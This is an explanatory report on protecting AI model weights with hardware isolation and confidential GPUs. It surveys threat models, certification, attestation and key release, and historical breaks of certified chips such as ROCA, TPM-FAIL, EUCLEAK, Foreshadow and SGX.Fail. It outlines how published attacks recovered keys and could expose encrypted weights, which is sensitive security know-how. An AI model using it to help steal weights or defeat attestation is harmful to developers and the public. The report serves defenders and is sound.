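# Vulnerabilities disclosed after certification in GPUs and confidential computing, and what they mean for protecting AI model weights

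## Model weights, hardware isolation and what a security claim says

Model weights are the learned numbers in a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Hardware isolation is a set of processor features that protect one program's data from other programs on the same machine and, in stronger versions, from the machine's operator. AI developers often run their models on servers that other companies own, and they increasingly cite hardware isolation as a reason to think the weights are safe there. Security researchers have broken such isolation many times, in some cases after a certifier or auditor had accepted the hardware as sound. How much a particular break matters depends on what the developer had claimed.

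*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, makes the standard case for guarding weights. Training a leading model takes data, know-how and a great deal of computing. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights doesn't have to train the model. The thief needs the model's architecture, which may be inferable from the structure of the weights, and computers to run it. RAND estimates that running it costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words). The developer can't monitor or restrict use of the stolen copy, and nobody can recall it. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

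A thief may not need the whole model file. Models still perform decently with each weight rounded to four bits, and RAND thinks a quarter of the weights might carry dangerous capabilities in some designs, though it doubts that one percent would be of much use. If an attack paper reports extracting a few kilobytes and the model fills terabytes, the attack breached isolation but hardly stole the model, unless those kilobytes include the key that decrypts the rest.

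### Where the weights lie

Developers normally encrypt the weights file on disk and when sending it over untrusted networks, which RAND asks for even at its lowest security level. But a server has to decrypt the file to run the model, and on an ordinary server the weights stay in plaintext (unencrypted) from then on.

Model weights arrive first in the memory of the CPU, the server's main processor. ANSSI, the French national cybersecurity agency, points out in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that a cloud provider can read the memory of its customers' virtual machines without restriction. The weights then cross a link called PCIe to the GPU, the chip that does the model's arithmetic. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) notes that an untrusted hypervisor, the software that creates and runs virtual machines, can leak data crossing this link unless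 the GPU is in its confidential mode.

The weights then stay in the GPU's own memory for as long as the service runs. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes this memory as a stable, read-only store that the GPU reads again for every pass through the model. Common serving software such as PyTorch and vLLM puts the weights there in large contiguous blocks, in a predictable order. Jain and colleagues argue that an attacker who obtains only raw bytes can therefore work out where layers begin and what shape they have. They have some reason to stress this risk because they are proposing a defence that scrambles the layout, but a predictable layout can only help an attacker. During computation, the GPU copies small slices of the weights into on-chip memory, the registers and caches beside its arithmetic units, and works on them there in plaintext. When a model is too big for one GPU, data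 also travels between GPUs over links that NVIDIA calls NVLink.

### What confidential computing adds

Confidential computing means hardware features that protect data during processing, even from the machine's operator. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) gives the industry's definition, which requires a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area of a processor where outsiders cannot view or alter the data, or alter the code. The processor encrypts whatever the TEE writes to ordinary memory and decrypts it when reading it back. A confidential virtual machine (CVM) is a whole virtual machine run inside a TEE; Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Each CVM has its own memory key, so CVMs on the same server cannot read each other's memory.

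The host is everything outside the CVM that the customer would rather not trust, namely the server's operator and the software it controls, including the hypervisor and the boot firmware. The customer still has to trust the trusted computing base (TCB), which is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. ANSSI divides the TCB into a manufacturer's part (the chip and its firmware) and a user's part (the software in the CVM). Confidential computing aims to remove the host from the TCB. It does not always succeed, even in principle, because cloud providers often supply the first firmware that runs inside the CVM, and the customer cannot easily replace or inspect it.

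A confidential GPU works with a confidential virtual machine (CVM) on the CPU. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes how the CVM encrypts the weights in its private memory and places the ciphertext in a staging buffer outside that memory, where the GPU can fetch it. The host therefore handles only ciphertext during this transfer. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs also encrypt the traffic between GPUs, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

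Sources conflict on whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt their memory. Jain and colleagues write that both Blackwell and the older Hopper generation control who may read GPU memory but leave its contents in plaintext. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) agrees about Hopper's H100 but states that the Blackwell B100 does encrypt its memory. This was hard to test because no cloud provider offered the B100 in confidential mode at the time. The cautious assumption is that weights in GPU memory are unencrypted and protected only by access controls, whatever the generation.

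### Which attackers

A threat model specifies which attackers and kinds of access a protection should withstand. ANSSI distinguishes between attackers who are another tenant on the same machine, a malicious administrator of the host, someone with physical access to the server, and the manufacturer or someone in its supply chain. Confidential computing is mainly meant to protect against the malicious administrator.

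The accounts differ on physical attacks. The Confidential Computing Consortium put "basic" physical attacks in scope, such as monitoring a bus or plugging an attack device into an existing port, and excluded long, invasive work such as probing a chip with an electron microscope. Three years later, ANSSI found that hardware vendors explicitly exclude physical attacks from what they promise. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier (2025) commented on an attack that used an interposer, a circuit board placed between the processor and memory module to observe or alter the traffic between them. He acknowledged that such attacks need physical access but said this is "exactly the threat model" TEEs are for.

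The consortium had warned that vendors differ on which attacks their protections cover, especially attacks that feed a processor old data. Such attacks violate freshness, the guarantee that data read from memory is the latest version written. A developer who wants to know what a chip protects against therefore has to read the vendor's threat model for that chip, which tends to cover less than general descriptions of confidential computing suggest.

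RAND's scale defines security levels by the attackers they are meant to stop, and it covers the whole organisation, of which the chip is a small part.

| Level | What the system can likely stop | Who that includes |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers, and experienced ones who attack at random |
| SL2 | Most professional opportunistic efforts, of moderate effort or without a particular target | Individual professionals, and capable groups for whom the target has low priority |
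| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Famous criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies able to run such operations more than 100 times a year |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | The handful of operations that the most capable states put first |

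RAND describes the top level, SL5, more cautiously than the others, saying that one could "plausibly" claim that an SL5 system stops these operations. In 2024 it also judged that nobody could yet reach SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) keeps RAND's term and its hedge, and begins turning the level into a standard for AI data centres.

Confidential computing first appears in RAND's list at SL4, with three conditions. The TEE must include protection against physical attack, which GPU TEEs lacked when RAND wrote. The weights must be encrypted with a key that is generated inside the TEE and stored only there. The TEE may run only audited, signed code that outputs the model's answers and nothing else. The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next step to take. ANSSI, by contrast, judges the technology not secure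 enough against a hostile administrator who mounts a targeted, active attack.

The two positions differ less than they seem to, because neither supports a security claim that rests on the chip alone. SL4 also requires four independent layers of security, each of which should hold even if all the others fail, and ANSSI recommends confidential computing as an additional layer.

### Three meanings of "certified"

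People call hardware certified based on quite different kinds of documents. A formal certificate is an independent body's finding that a specific version and configuration of a product met a stated standard. The best-known scheme is Common Criteria, in which laboratories test products against written security requirements. The evaluators try only the attacks they know of at the time. If the vendor changes the firmware a month later, customers are running a version that the evaluators never examined.

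In October 2025, ANSSI, which issues Common Criteria certificates, wrote that it had certified several TEEs but none that let a remote customer verify what was running inside. None of the confidential-computing platforms from AMD, Arm and Intel had gone through a Common Criteria evaluation, and no set of Common Criteria requirements existed for such platforms.

An audit report is narrower and often more useful. A company gives outside experts access to a system, and they write down what they find. ANSSI cites the security firm Trail of Bits' August 2025 report on WhatsApp's Private Processing as a good source of realistic attack scenarios. Auditors can examine the deployment a company actually runs, including the software around the chip, while a certificate may cover only a component. But their findings apply only to the code and access they had during the audit, and may no longer hold after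 the next release.

Attestation is a signed report from a chip that lists the hardware and software it is running, including the processor model, the firmware version, whether confidential mode is on, and a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the software. The vendor issues digital certificates for the keys that sign these reports, which may explain some of the confusion between attestation and certification. A GPU's report can establish that the hardware is genuine and runs authentic NVIDIA firmware, but authentic firmware can still have vulnerabilities. NVIDIA's slogan for its attestation tools, "Establish Absolute Trust in Your GPU Infrastructure", therefore overstates what they can show. An attestation describes the exact configuration at the time of the report, whereas a security certification can be out of date, but attestation involves no human evaluation of whether that configuration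 resists attack.

### How a server gets the key to the weights

Suppose a developer rents a GPU server from a cloud provider that it does not fully trust. The developer uploads the encrypted weights and leaves the key with a key broker, a service that releases the key only after checking an attestation. The broker has to be outside the cloud provider's control. ANSSI observes that many customers use their cloud provider's own key service, in which case they still have to trust the provider.

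The software image from which the CVM starts cannot contain the key, because the host handles that image unencrypted. So the CVM starts without it and asks. The exchange then follows a pattern that the Confidential Computing Consortium lays out:

1. The broker sends a random number, the challenge.
2. The processor writes a report with the hash of the software it loaded, its firmware version and the challenge, and signs it with its attestation key. This is a secret that should never leave the chip, since whoever copies it can forge reports.
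3. The GPU supplies a report of its own. NVIDIA runs services for verifying such reports remotely, for looking up the expected firmware values and for checking whether a certificate is still valid.
4. The broker makes the checks in the table below. If all of them pass, it sends the key over an encrypted channel that ends inside the CVM.
5. The CVM decrypts the weights in its protected memory and passes them over the encrypted link to the GPU.

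| The broker checks | A pass shows that | It assumes that |
|---|---|---|
| The certificate chain, from the vendor's root certificate down to the attestation key | A key that the vendor vouches for signed the report | The key exists only inside a genuine chip, and the vendor promptly revokes any key that leaks |
| The software measurement, against the expected hash | The CVM started from the image that the developer approved | The hash covers all code that can touch the weights, the host cannot change that code later, and the code does not itself leak |
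| The firmware version, against a minimum | The chips report a patched version | Flawed firmware cannot report a false version, and the accepted version has no hole that an attacker knows |
| The recency of the request, by finding its own challenge in the signed report | The chip signed after the broker asked | The chip that signed belongs to the machine that will receive the key |

(Engineers often call recency "freshness" too, though it has nothing to do with the freshness of memory.)

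Some of these assumptions are doubtful even without an attack. A host can add memory pages to a CVM after it has started, and ANSSI warns that the attestation report does not reflect them. The approved image must therefore verify any further code before running it. In October 2025, customers of cloud services could not check that whole sequence, partly because providers often withheld the first firmware from review. The assumption about recency is easy to overlook. A valid report shows only that some TEE produced it. Showing that this TEE is the one at the other end of the connection takes a further step, such as having the processor sign a key for the encrypted channel as part of the report.

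The firmware check depends on TCB recovery, which means patching a broken TCB and changing attestation so that a verifier can recognise unpatched machines. In the consortium's account, the new attestation evidence helps only if the old, flawed firmware cannot imitate it, and a permanent part of the chip has to guarantee that. If the flaw is in the permanent part, a patch will not restore the check.

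The broker checks the machine once, at the start, and the consortium claims only that attestation shows the machine was in a trusted state when the report was made. After that, the weights depend on the CPU's memory encryption, the link and the GPU's access rules for as long as the service runs. The broker is also part of the TCB, since it holds a copy of the key. On a strict reading, the arrangement therefore fails to meet RAND's SL4 condition that the key exist only inside the TEE.

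### The chain as evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. A developer might use the key-release chain in one to support the claim that nobody at the cloud company can copy the weights. Roughly, the argument would be that the cloud company stores only encrypted weights, that the key goes only to machines that pass the broker's checks, that a machine that passes is a genuine, patched TEE running approved code, and that this code outputs only the model's answers. The broker's log of signed reports is evidence about which machines got the key, and an audit of the code is evidence about what it outputs. The claim that the TEE isolates its contents is mostly an assumption, based on the vendor's documentation and on researchers not having broken it so far.

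A later disclosure usually leaves the evidence untouched. If researchers extract the attestation key from a genuine chip, every report in the broker's log still verifies and every hash still matches. But the log no longer shows that the weights went into a TEE, because that inference assumed the key was secret, and someone with a copied key could have produced the same reports on an ordinary computer. This holds even if no weights were stolen; the researchers may have worked on a test machine with no AI model on it. Conversely, an experiment that recovers real weights from a GPU without confidential mode is alarming for anyone who relies on such GPUs, but it may not weaken the chain described here.

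The developer's options depend on which assumption failed. After a firmware flaw, the developer can set the broker to require a newer version, and the claim may hold again for machines started after that. Any key released to a vulnerable machine before the patch may still have been exposed. If the attack requires physical access to the server, the developer can limit the claim to attackers without that access and rely on locks and guards to stop the others. This is reasonable in a building the developer controls, but much less so when the guards work for the company the developer was trying not to rely on.

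## Certified chips that failed later, 2017 to 2024

Researchers were breaking certified hardware well before confidential GPUs went on sale. The best-documented cases involve smart-card chips and trusted platform modules (TPMs), which are small chips that store a computer's cryptographic keys and sign messages with them. Both kinds of chip do little besides keep keys secret, and specialist laboratories test them for exactly that. A GPU is far more complicated, so evaluating one is likely to give less assurance than evaluating these chips did.

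### ROCA: keys that anyone could compute

In October 2017 researchers led from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic announced a flaw in security chips made by the German company Infineon. For many of these chips, anyone who had a public RSA key could compute the matching private key. An RSA public key contains the product of two large secret primes, and its security depends on nobody being able to work out which two. Infineon's software library did not choose the primes freely. It built each prime *p* in the form

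p = k × M + (65537^a mod M)

where M is a fixed product of small primes and only k and a vary. This leaves far fewer candidates than there should be. An attacker guesses the remainder that *p* leaves on division by a number derived from M, and a factoring method due to the mathematician Don Coppersmith finds the rest (hence the name, "Return of Coppersmith's Attack").

Breaking a key on rented Amazon computers would cost at most $76 for a 1024-bit key and about $40,000 for a 2048-bit key, according to CRoCS's *Public disclosure*, the university laboratory's notice. The attacker does not need physical access to the chip. Vulnerable keys are also easy to find, because the product of two such primes has a recognisable remainder too. *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec, 2017) reports that this check takes microseconds on an ordinary laptop and estimates that the flaw affected at least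 tens of millions of devices.

The affected products included devices certified under FIPS 140-2, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules at the time, and under Common Criteria at EAL5+. The evaluation assurance level (EAL) runs from 1 to 7 and measures how thoroughly evaluators examined a product, not how secure it is. CRoCS traced the flaw in certified devices back to at least 2012, so it went unreported for about five years.

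Certification missed the flaw partly because the chip's random number generator worked properly. An evaluator who tested only the generator would have found nothing wrong, because the flaw was in the arithmetic that turned random numbers into primes. The researchers found it by studying a large collection of keys exported from smart cards, without taking a chip apart. Nemec also blamed secrecy. Infineon had kept the design and code closed, so only the company and its evaluators could have noticed the odd construction of the primes directly.

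Estonia used the chips in its national identity cards. According to anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017), the authorities blocked the vulnerable cards on 3 November 2017 and issued new certificates for them. These digital certificates tie a citizen to a key, and replacing them did not alter the chip's Common Criteria certificate.

### TPM-FAIL: a tested property that did not hold

*TPM-FAIL*, by Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues, disclosed flaws in TPMs in November 2019 after measuring how long they take to produce signatures. The evaluators were supposed to check timing, so they cannot be excused for failing to think of an unusual attack, as one could argue they can for ROCA. A Common Criteria evaluation can follow a protection profile, a standard list of requirements for one type of product, and the TPM profile explicitly required resistance to timing attacks.

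The signatures in question use a method called ECDSA. To sign a message m, the chip picks a fresh secret number k, derives a value r from it, and computes

s = k⁻¹ (H(m) + d·r) mod n

where d is the private key, H(m) is a hash of the message and n is a public constant. The chip publishes r and s. Anyone who learns k for a single signature can solve the equation for d. Knowing a few bits of k is also enough, provided the attacker has enough signatures to combine. On the flawed TPMs, signing was slightly quicker when k began with a run of zeros. The researchers therefore timed many signatures, kept the quick ones, and used a mathematical technique for finding short vectors in lattices to recover d.

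| Target | Attacker's position | Signatures needed | Collection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STMicroelectronics TPM chip | Administrator on the machine | 39,980 | 80 minutes |
| Intel firmware TPM | Administrator on the machine | 1,248 | 4 minutes |
| Intel firmware TPM | Ordinary user on the machine | 15,042 | 18 minutes |
| Intel firmware TPM in a VPN server | Client elsewhere on the local network | 44,032 | About 5 hours |

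The STMicroelectronics chip held a Common Criteria certificate at EAL4+. Moghimi and colleagues recovered its key as administrators of the machine, which still counts as a failure of the chip because a TPM should protect its keys even when an attacker controls the operating system. They write in their conclusion that a remote attack extracted keys from a TPM certified against such leakage, but their results show remote recovery only from Intel's firmware TPM, which is software running on a small processor inside Intel's chipset.

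Moghimi and colleagues do not date the flaw in the certified chip or explain how the laboratory's timing tests missed it. They note that code that always takes the same time is hard to write, and Intel told them that its firmware contained an outdated version of its own cryptographic library. Intel learned of the problem on 1 February 2019 and released its patch on 12 November. STMicroelectronics learned on 15 May, and by 12 September the researchers had confirmed that an updated version of the chip resisted the attack. They recommended replacing vulnerable TPMs where patching was not feasible. They also wanted evaluation to continue after certification, which is reasonable because attacks improve every year.

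### EUCLEAK: fourteen years and about eighty evaluations

Moghimi and colleagues had also timed a TPM from Infineon. Its signing time varied, but they could not connect the variation to the secret number k and reported no attack. In September 2024 the French security laboratory NinjaLab published EUCLEAK, an attack that recovers ECDSA keys from Infineon chips. The time these chips take to compute k⁻¹ depends on secret data, and a probe held close to the chip picks up the variation in its electromagnetic emissions. It is plausible that the 2019 group had seen an effect of the same weakness but lacked the equipment to exploit it.

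NinjaLab demonstrated the attack on a YubiKey, a small USB device for logging in. A reader's comment under Schneier on Security's *YubiKey Side-Channel Attack* (2024) quotes the paper's account of the certification history. By NinjaLab's estimate, the flaw had existed for more than 14 years, during which the chips and the vulnerable part of the library went through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations and nearly 30 certificate maintenances. The evaluations included vulnerability analysis, in which the laboratory tries to break the product, at AVA_VAN 4 for TPMs and AVA_VAN 5 for the other products. These are the top two grades, and AVA_VAN 5 assumes an attacker with high skill and resources.

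The eighty evaluations probably gave fewer than eighty independent chances to catch the mistake, because Common Criteria lets evaluators reuse earlier results for components that have not changed. This saves a great deal of work, and it may be how one flaw in a shared library got through so many times.

The attacker needs physical possession of the device and specialist equipment, so the attack is much less worrying for the average YubiKey owner than ROCA was for an Estonian cardholder. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how the security firm NCC Group reproduced it. YubiKeys with firmware 5.7 or later are not vulnerable, but owners cannot update a YubiKey's firmware, so older keys will always have the flaw.

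### What happens to the certificate

The vendors' responses to these flaws are much easier to find than the certifiers' responses. CRoCS lists software updates from Microsoft, Google and several computer makers, and Moghimi and colleagues record the updated STMicroelectronics chip. Neither mentions a certifier suspending or withdrawing a certificate. When NinjaLab published its findings, it understood that Infineon had a patched library that had not yet passed a Common Criteria evaluation, so for a while the certified version still had the known flaw.

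Publishing a flaw does not cancel a Common Criteria certificate. The international rules on keeping certificates current deal mostly with changes to the product. For a minor change, the vendor submits an analysis and the certifier extends the certificate to the new version, which is the "maintenance" that NinjaLab counted. A major change requires a new evaluation. Neither procedure tests whether an unchanged product still resists the latest attacks. That requires someone to commission a reassessment, in which a laboratory repeats the vulnerability analysis.

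The European Union's version of Common Criteria (EUCC) puts more of the burden on the vendor. It came into use in February 2025, after all three of these disclosures. Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482 requires certificate holders to have procedures for handling vulnerabilities and to analyse the impact of any that might affect the certified product, including an estimate of how capable an attacker would have to be. If a flaw is likely to mean that the product no longer conforms to its certificate, the holder must report it to the certification body and propose a remedy. The certification body can suspend the certificate and, if the holder does not fix the problem, withdraw it. Had EUCC applied in 2017, it would have required a documented decision about Infineon's certificate, but it would not have led to the flaw being found any sooner.

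FIPS 140-3, the successor to the standard that the ROCA chips had met, ties validation even more tightly to a specific version. The American standards agency NIST runs the validation programme with its Canadian counterpart. A patched version of a validated module has no validation until the vendor takes it back through the programme, although there is a shorter route for fixing publicly listed vulnerabilities. The programme lists validations as active, historical or revoked. American agencies may keep using a module on the historical list if they accept the risk, but they may not rely on a revoked validation. An operator bound by these rules may therefore have to choose between a validated module with a known vulnerability and a patched one without validation, and a purchasing rule that requires only FIPS validation favours the vulnerable one.

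Customers of cloud and AI companies are more likely to receive a SOC 2 report than any of these certificates. In a SOC 2 audit, an accountant examines a company's own controls, such as who may enter the data centre or how quickly staff install patches. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they operated over a past period, commonly six or twelve months. If the auditor found that a company installed patches on time between January and June, that remains true after a new chip flaw is disclosed in July. But the auditor never tested whether the processor isolates its contents, so the report was never evidence of that. After a disclosure, the report is useful only indirectly, because it gives some reason to expect that the company will patch promptly.

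### Foreshadow and SGX

Attestation should do better than any of these documents, because the vendor can change what counts as an acceptable machine and every verifier can apply the change at its next check. Intel has the most experience with this through Software Guard Extensions (SGX), an older relative of TDX that protects only a selected part of a program, called an enclave.

Foreshadow, disclosed on 14 August 2018, showed why Intel needed the practice. Modern processors predict what a program will need next and start that work early. If a prediction is wrong or the access is forbidden, the processor discards the result, but traces remain in its caches. Foreshadow exploited the fact that the processor could briefly use data from its innermost cache before it finished checking permissions. Enclave data sits in that cache in plaintext, so an attacker who controlled the operating system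 could read an enclave's memory, including that of the enclave holding the machine's attestation key. Dark Reading's *Foreshadow, SGX & the Failure of Trusted Execution* stressed that even perfectly written enclave software was vulnerable. Enclave developers could only wait for Intel's patch and then insist on patched machines.

### TCB recovery, step by step

A requirement that machines be patched is hard to enforce, because an attacker may control an unpatched machine and make it report that it is patched. Intel addresses this with TCB recovery, which its *Software Security Guidance* describes for both SGX and TDX.

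1. **Patch.** Intel writes and signs a fix, usually to the processor's microcode, the low-level code that carries out its instructions. The server's operator has to install it. On older SGX systems this meant an update to the BIOS, the firmware that starts the computer. On newer ones the operating system can load the fix while the machine is running, but it must then shut down every enclave before it can update the security version.
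2. **New security version.** The fix raises a security version number inside the processor. The processor uses this number when it derives its secret keys, and a given version can derive keys only for itself and for earlier versions. Old microcode therefore cannot produce the new keys.
3. **New signing material.** In the newer scheme, each processor has a Provisioning Certification Key with which it vouches for its attestation keys. Intel's *SGX PCK Certificate CRL Spec 1.4* defines that key as unique to the processor and its TCB, so the patched machine has a new one. The operator fetches a new certificate for it from Intel.
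4. **Updated reference data.** Intel signs and publishes a new edition of its "TCB info". Fortanix, a company that sells confidential-computing software, describes this as a summary of which security updates exist and which versions Intel considers insecure.
5. **Refusal.** Each verifier obtains the new data and stops accepting reports from older versions. For model weights the verifier is the key broker, and refusal means that it withholds the decryption key.

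Replacing the keys matters as much as installing the patch. An attacker who used Foreshadow to steal an attestation key before the operator installed the fix can keep signing reports for the old version forever. Those reports become worthless only when verifiers refuse the old version, so a verifier that skips the fifth step gains little from the first four.

Recovery also cannot repair everything. Intel's *SGX Attestation Technical Details* notes that some components, such as the processor's logic, are immutable, and microcode may not be able to fix a physical attack such as WireTap, which extracted an SGX attestation key through the memory bus. The same document warns that a fully patched machine may still not receive an "UpToDate" result, because some configurations are less secure than others. A broker that accepts only "UpToDate" may therefore reject patched machines, but accepting other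 results requires someone who understands each of them.

### SGX.Fail: known to be broken, still trusted

van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, in *SoK*, tested how well this worked in practice. Their study, generally known as SGX.Fail, dates from 2022, when many SGX systems still used an older attestation scheme. A verifier in that scheme forwarded the machine's report to an Intel server, and the server replied with a status. TRUSTED meant that the machine had fixes for all known compromises. GROUP_OUT_OF_DATE meant that a known vulnerability affected it.

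The researchers first measured how long patches took to arrive. They downloaded every BIOS update they could find from six computer and motherboard makers and searched them for Intel's microcode. About 5,300 of the roughly 173,000 microcode updates were the first to fix one of six SGX vulnerabilities on a particular product. The median maker took 52 days after public disclosure to get a fix to half of its products. HP took 25 days and Lenovo 125. These figures are optimistic because they leave out products that never received a fix and don't account for whether owners installed one. A large cloud company with its own firmware engineers may patch much faster than the owner of a desktop PC, though.

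Van Schaik and colleagues' more troubling finding was that Intel's server still rated machines affected by ÆPIC Leak as TRUSTED two months after the flaw became public. Researchers had told Intel about the flaw, which exposes data from SGX enclaves, in December 2021, and it was made public on 9 August 2022. Intel had planned the TCB recovery for 7 March 2023, seven months after publication. It moved the date to 29 November 2022 for some processors only after the researchers got in touch, while popular servers and desktops had to wait until January 2023. The project's website, *SGX.Fail: How Stuff Gets eXposed*, explains that Intel's service may delay rejecting unpatched machines to give vendors time to update them, but this also gives attackers more time.

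The researchers then used that grace period against Secret Network, a blockchain that processes encrypted transactions inside SGX enclaves. Every node held the same 32-byte secret, the "consensus seed", from which it derived the keys to all private data. The existing nodes effectively acted as a key broker, checking the attestation of each new machine that joined and sending it the seed in encrypted form.

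The researchers bought a server with an affected Intel Xeon processor and joined the network in the ordinary way. The server passed attestation because Intel still vouched for it. They then used ÆPIC Leak to obtain the encryption key that protected the server's copy of the seed. The flaw exposed only fragments of the key's expanded form, but that form is redundant enough for them to calculate the rest. With the seed, they could decrypt any private transaction made since the chain began, although they tested this only on their own transactions.

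Secret Network stopped new registrations on 4 October 2022, three days after the researchers confirmed the problem. The freeze could not undo the exposure of older data, because the seed had never changed. Secret Network's developers estimated that 4 percent of the nodes registered before the freeze were potentially vulnerable. SGX.Fail adds that a careful attacker could have prepared without leaving a registration on the blockchain, and that nobody can be certain whether anyone did.

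None of this involved model weights, but the setup closely resembles one in which a broker releases the key to encrypted weights. The attackers needed 32 bytes, every signature they presented was genuine, and a verifier following Intel's advice would have accepted them. If a developer encrypts a model once and uses the same key on every server, a single machine in this condition could expose the model to anyone who also has the encrypted file.

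The other target was PowerDVD, a program that plays ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs and used SGX to hide the disc keys. This time Intel's service correctly reported unpatched machines as GROUP_OUT_OF_DATE, but CyberLink, which makes PowerDVD, accepted them anyway, presumably because few people will update their BIOS to watch a film. The researchers used Foreshadow, by then four years old, to extract the attestation keys from an unpatched machine, and signed their own reports with them. They could then run CyberLink's enclave software outside SGX, and CyberLink's server sent it the disc keys.

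### Who sets the grace period now

Intel's newer attestation scheme for data centres, DCAP, moves part of this decision to the verifier. A company checking a machine downloads Intel's reference data and does the verification itself. By default, Intel makes updated data available about six to eight weeks after it discloses a vulnerability. A verifier that asks for early data can get it as soon as the day of disclosure, unless Intel has deferred publication. Intel also numbers each recovery event and explains how verifiers can request the reference data for an earlier one.

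A model developer that runs a key broker can set the grace period to zero, but the cloud company installs the patches. With no grace period, the model won't start on any server the cloud company has not yet patched. If most servers are unpatched, the service loses capacity or stops, so the developer has to decide in advance how much disruption it would tolerate. A developer that has never looked at the setting has in effect accepted Intel's grace period of six to eight weeks.

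Delays can also be unintentional. In a recovery covering several Ice Lake and Coffee Lake processors, Intel told infrastructure providers to obtain new platform certificates and customers with a local cache of reference data to refresh it. A broker with a stale cache keeps applying the old rules, and all its checks pass. Intel updated the other affected products later, so a developer with a mixed fleet had more than one deadline to track.

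### The end of SGX

In 2026 Intel announced that Diamond Rapids, its forthcoming generation of Xeon server processors, would be the last to support SGX. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*, the company will concentrate on TDX and provide security updates for existing SGX systems into the early 2030s. Intel said that customers prefer to protect whole virtual machines, which spares them from rewriting their programs around enclaves. It did not cite security as a reason, despite Foreshadow and SGX.Fail.

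Moving to TDX does not avoid the problems of SGX. Tom's Hardware points out that TDX has also had numerous vulnerabilities, including flaws in attestation. The two technologies rely on the same Intel root certificate and the same recovery process, and on current processors the software that signs TDX reports runs in an SGX enclave. Intel will presumably need to run that software somewhere else after Diamond Rapids. The company has promised enhanced attestation for TDX but has not given a date.

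## The first confidential GPUs, 2022 to 2026

TDX matters to AI developers mostly because NVIDIA's confidential GPU mode works only alongside a CVM, usually one that runs under Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. NVIDIA announced the H100, the first GPU with such a mode, in March 2022. Early users could try the mode from July 2023, and NVIDIA later made it generally available for CVMs with a single GPU.

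The idea for confidential GPUs came from copy protection for films. NVIDIA GPUs can set aside a region of memory for decrypted video frames. Any part of the chip that reads from that region faults if it tries to write outside it, except for the circuit that drives the screen. NVIDIA's engineers first reused this mechanism on the Ampere generation and tried it with Microsoft. The Ampere version kept data secret but not code, and it could not protect either from tampering. A full confidential mode needed new hardware, which the engineers requested when the H100's design was already far along.

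### What NVIDIA promised

NVIDIA's launch white paper, *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), set out three goals: the host should not be able to read a customer's code or data, the host should not be able to alter them, and an interposer on the PCIe link or the server's DDR memory should not leak them. NVIDIA also committed to resisting attempts to load old firmware or replay old data. It excluded denial of service and "sophisticated" physical attacks, such as opening the chip package to probe the wiring inside.

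NVIDIA's goal for DDR memory is odd, because that memory belongs to the CPU and is encrypted by Intel or AMD. ANSSI found that such vendors exclude physical attacks, so a developer who quoted NVIDIA's goal as a guarantee would promise more than the CPU's maker does. Nertney was more careful about the early software, advising developers to use it only with representative data and code because it might not support every claim in the paper.

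### From reset to the first workload

Every check on an H100 depends on its root of trust, the part that nothing else verifies. The root of trust consists of boot code that nobody can change after manufacture and a private identity key that NVIDIA burns into the chip's fuses. Nertney writes that NVIDIA destroys all other copies of the private key, but customers cannot verify this.

The host turns confidential mode on by setting a bit in a small memory chip attached to the GPU and then resetting the GPU. The reset wipes the GPU's memory before the next customer can use it. Several small processors inside the GPU then start in turn, and each piece of firmware runs only if it carries a valid NVIDIA signature. The GPU also records hashes of what it loads, a process called measured boot. These hashes let a customer see which approved version ran and reject one with a known flaw.

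The H100 has room for 64 measurements. NVIDIA considered it impractical to measure every register and all of the memory, so it chose the states it thought most important for security. A report can therefore match on every measurement while the rest of the chip's state goes unchecked.

Normally, the host can reach the GPU's memory and its control registers, which hold the chip's settings, through address windows on the PCIe link. Confidential mode blocks most of this access and reserves most of the GPU's memory as a protected region. The parts of the GPU that do the model's arithmetic cannot write outside that region, and the copy engines, which move data in bulk, must encrypt any data they move out of it.

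Next, the NVIDIA driver inside the CVM opens a secure session with the GPU. The two sides run a Diffie-Hellman exchange, in which each sends a public value and both compute the same secret, which someone who sees only the public values cannot compute. They derive all their other keys from this secret. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a paper by IBM and Ohio State University researchers, counts 44 such keys on an H100. Six protect traffic with the processor that manages the GPU's resources, and six protect traffic with its security processor. The other 32 belong to the eight copy engines, which use different keys for each direction and for the operating system and ordinary programs.

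The weights can now cross the link through the staging buffer, which NVIDIA calls a bounce buffer, and a copy engine decrypts them on arrival. The encryption method, AES-GCM, attaches a tag to each message, and the tag no longer matches if anyone alters the message. Each message also needs a different number, called an initialisation vector. Both ends increment this number independently, so if the host resends an old message, the receiver decrypts it with the wrong number and rejects it. In NVIDIA's early figures, the CPU could encrypt only about 4 GB per second. At that rate, filling an H100's 80 GB takes about 20 seconds, which is tolerable for weights because they cross the link only once.

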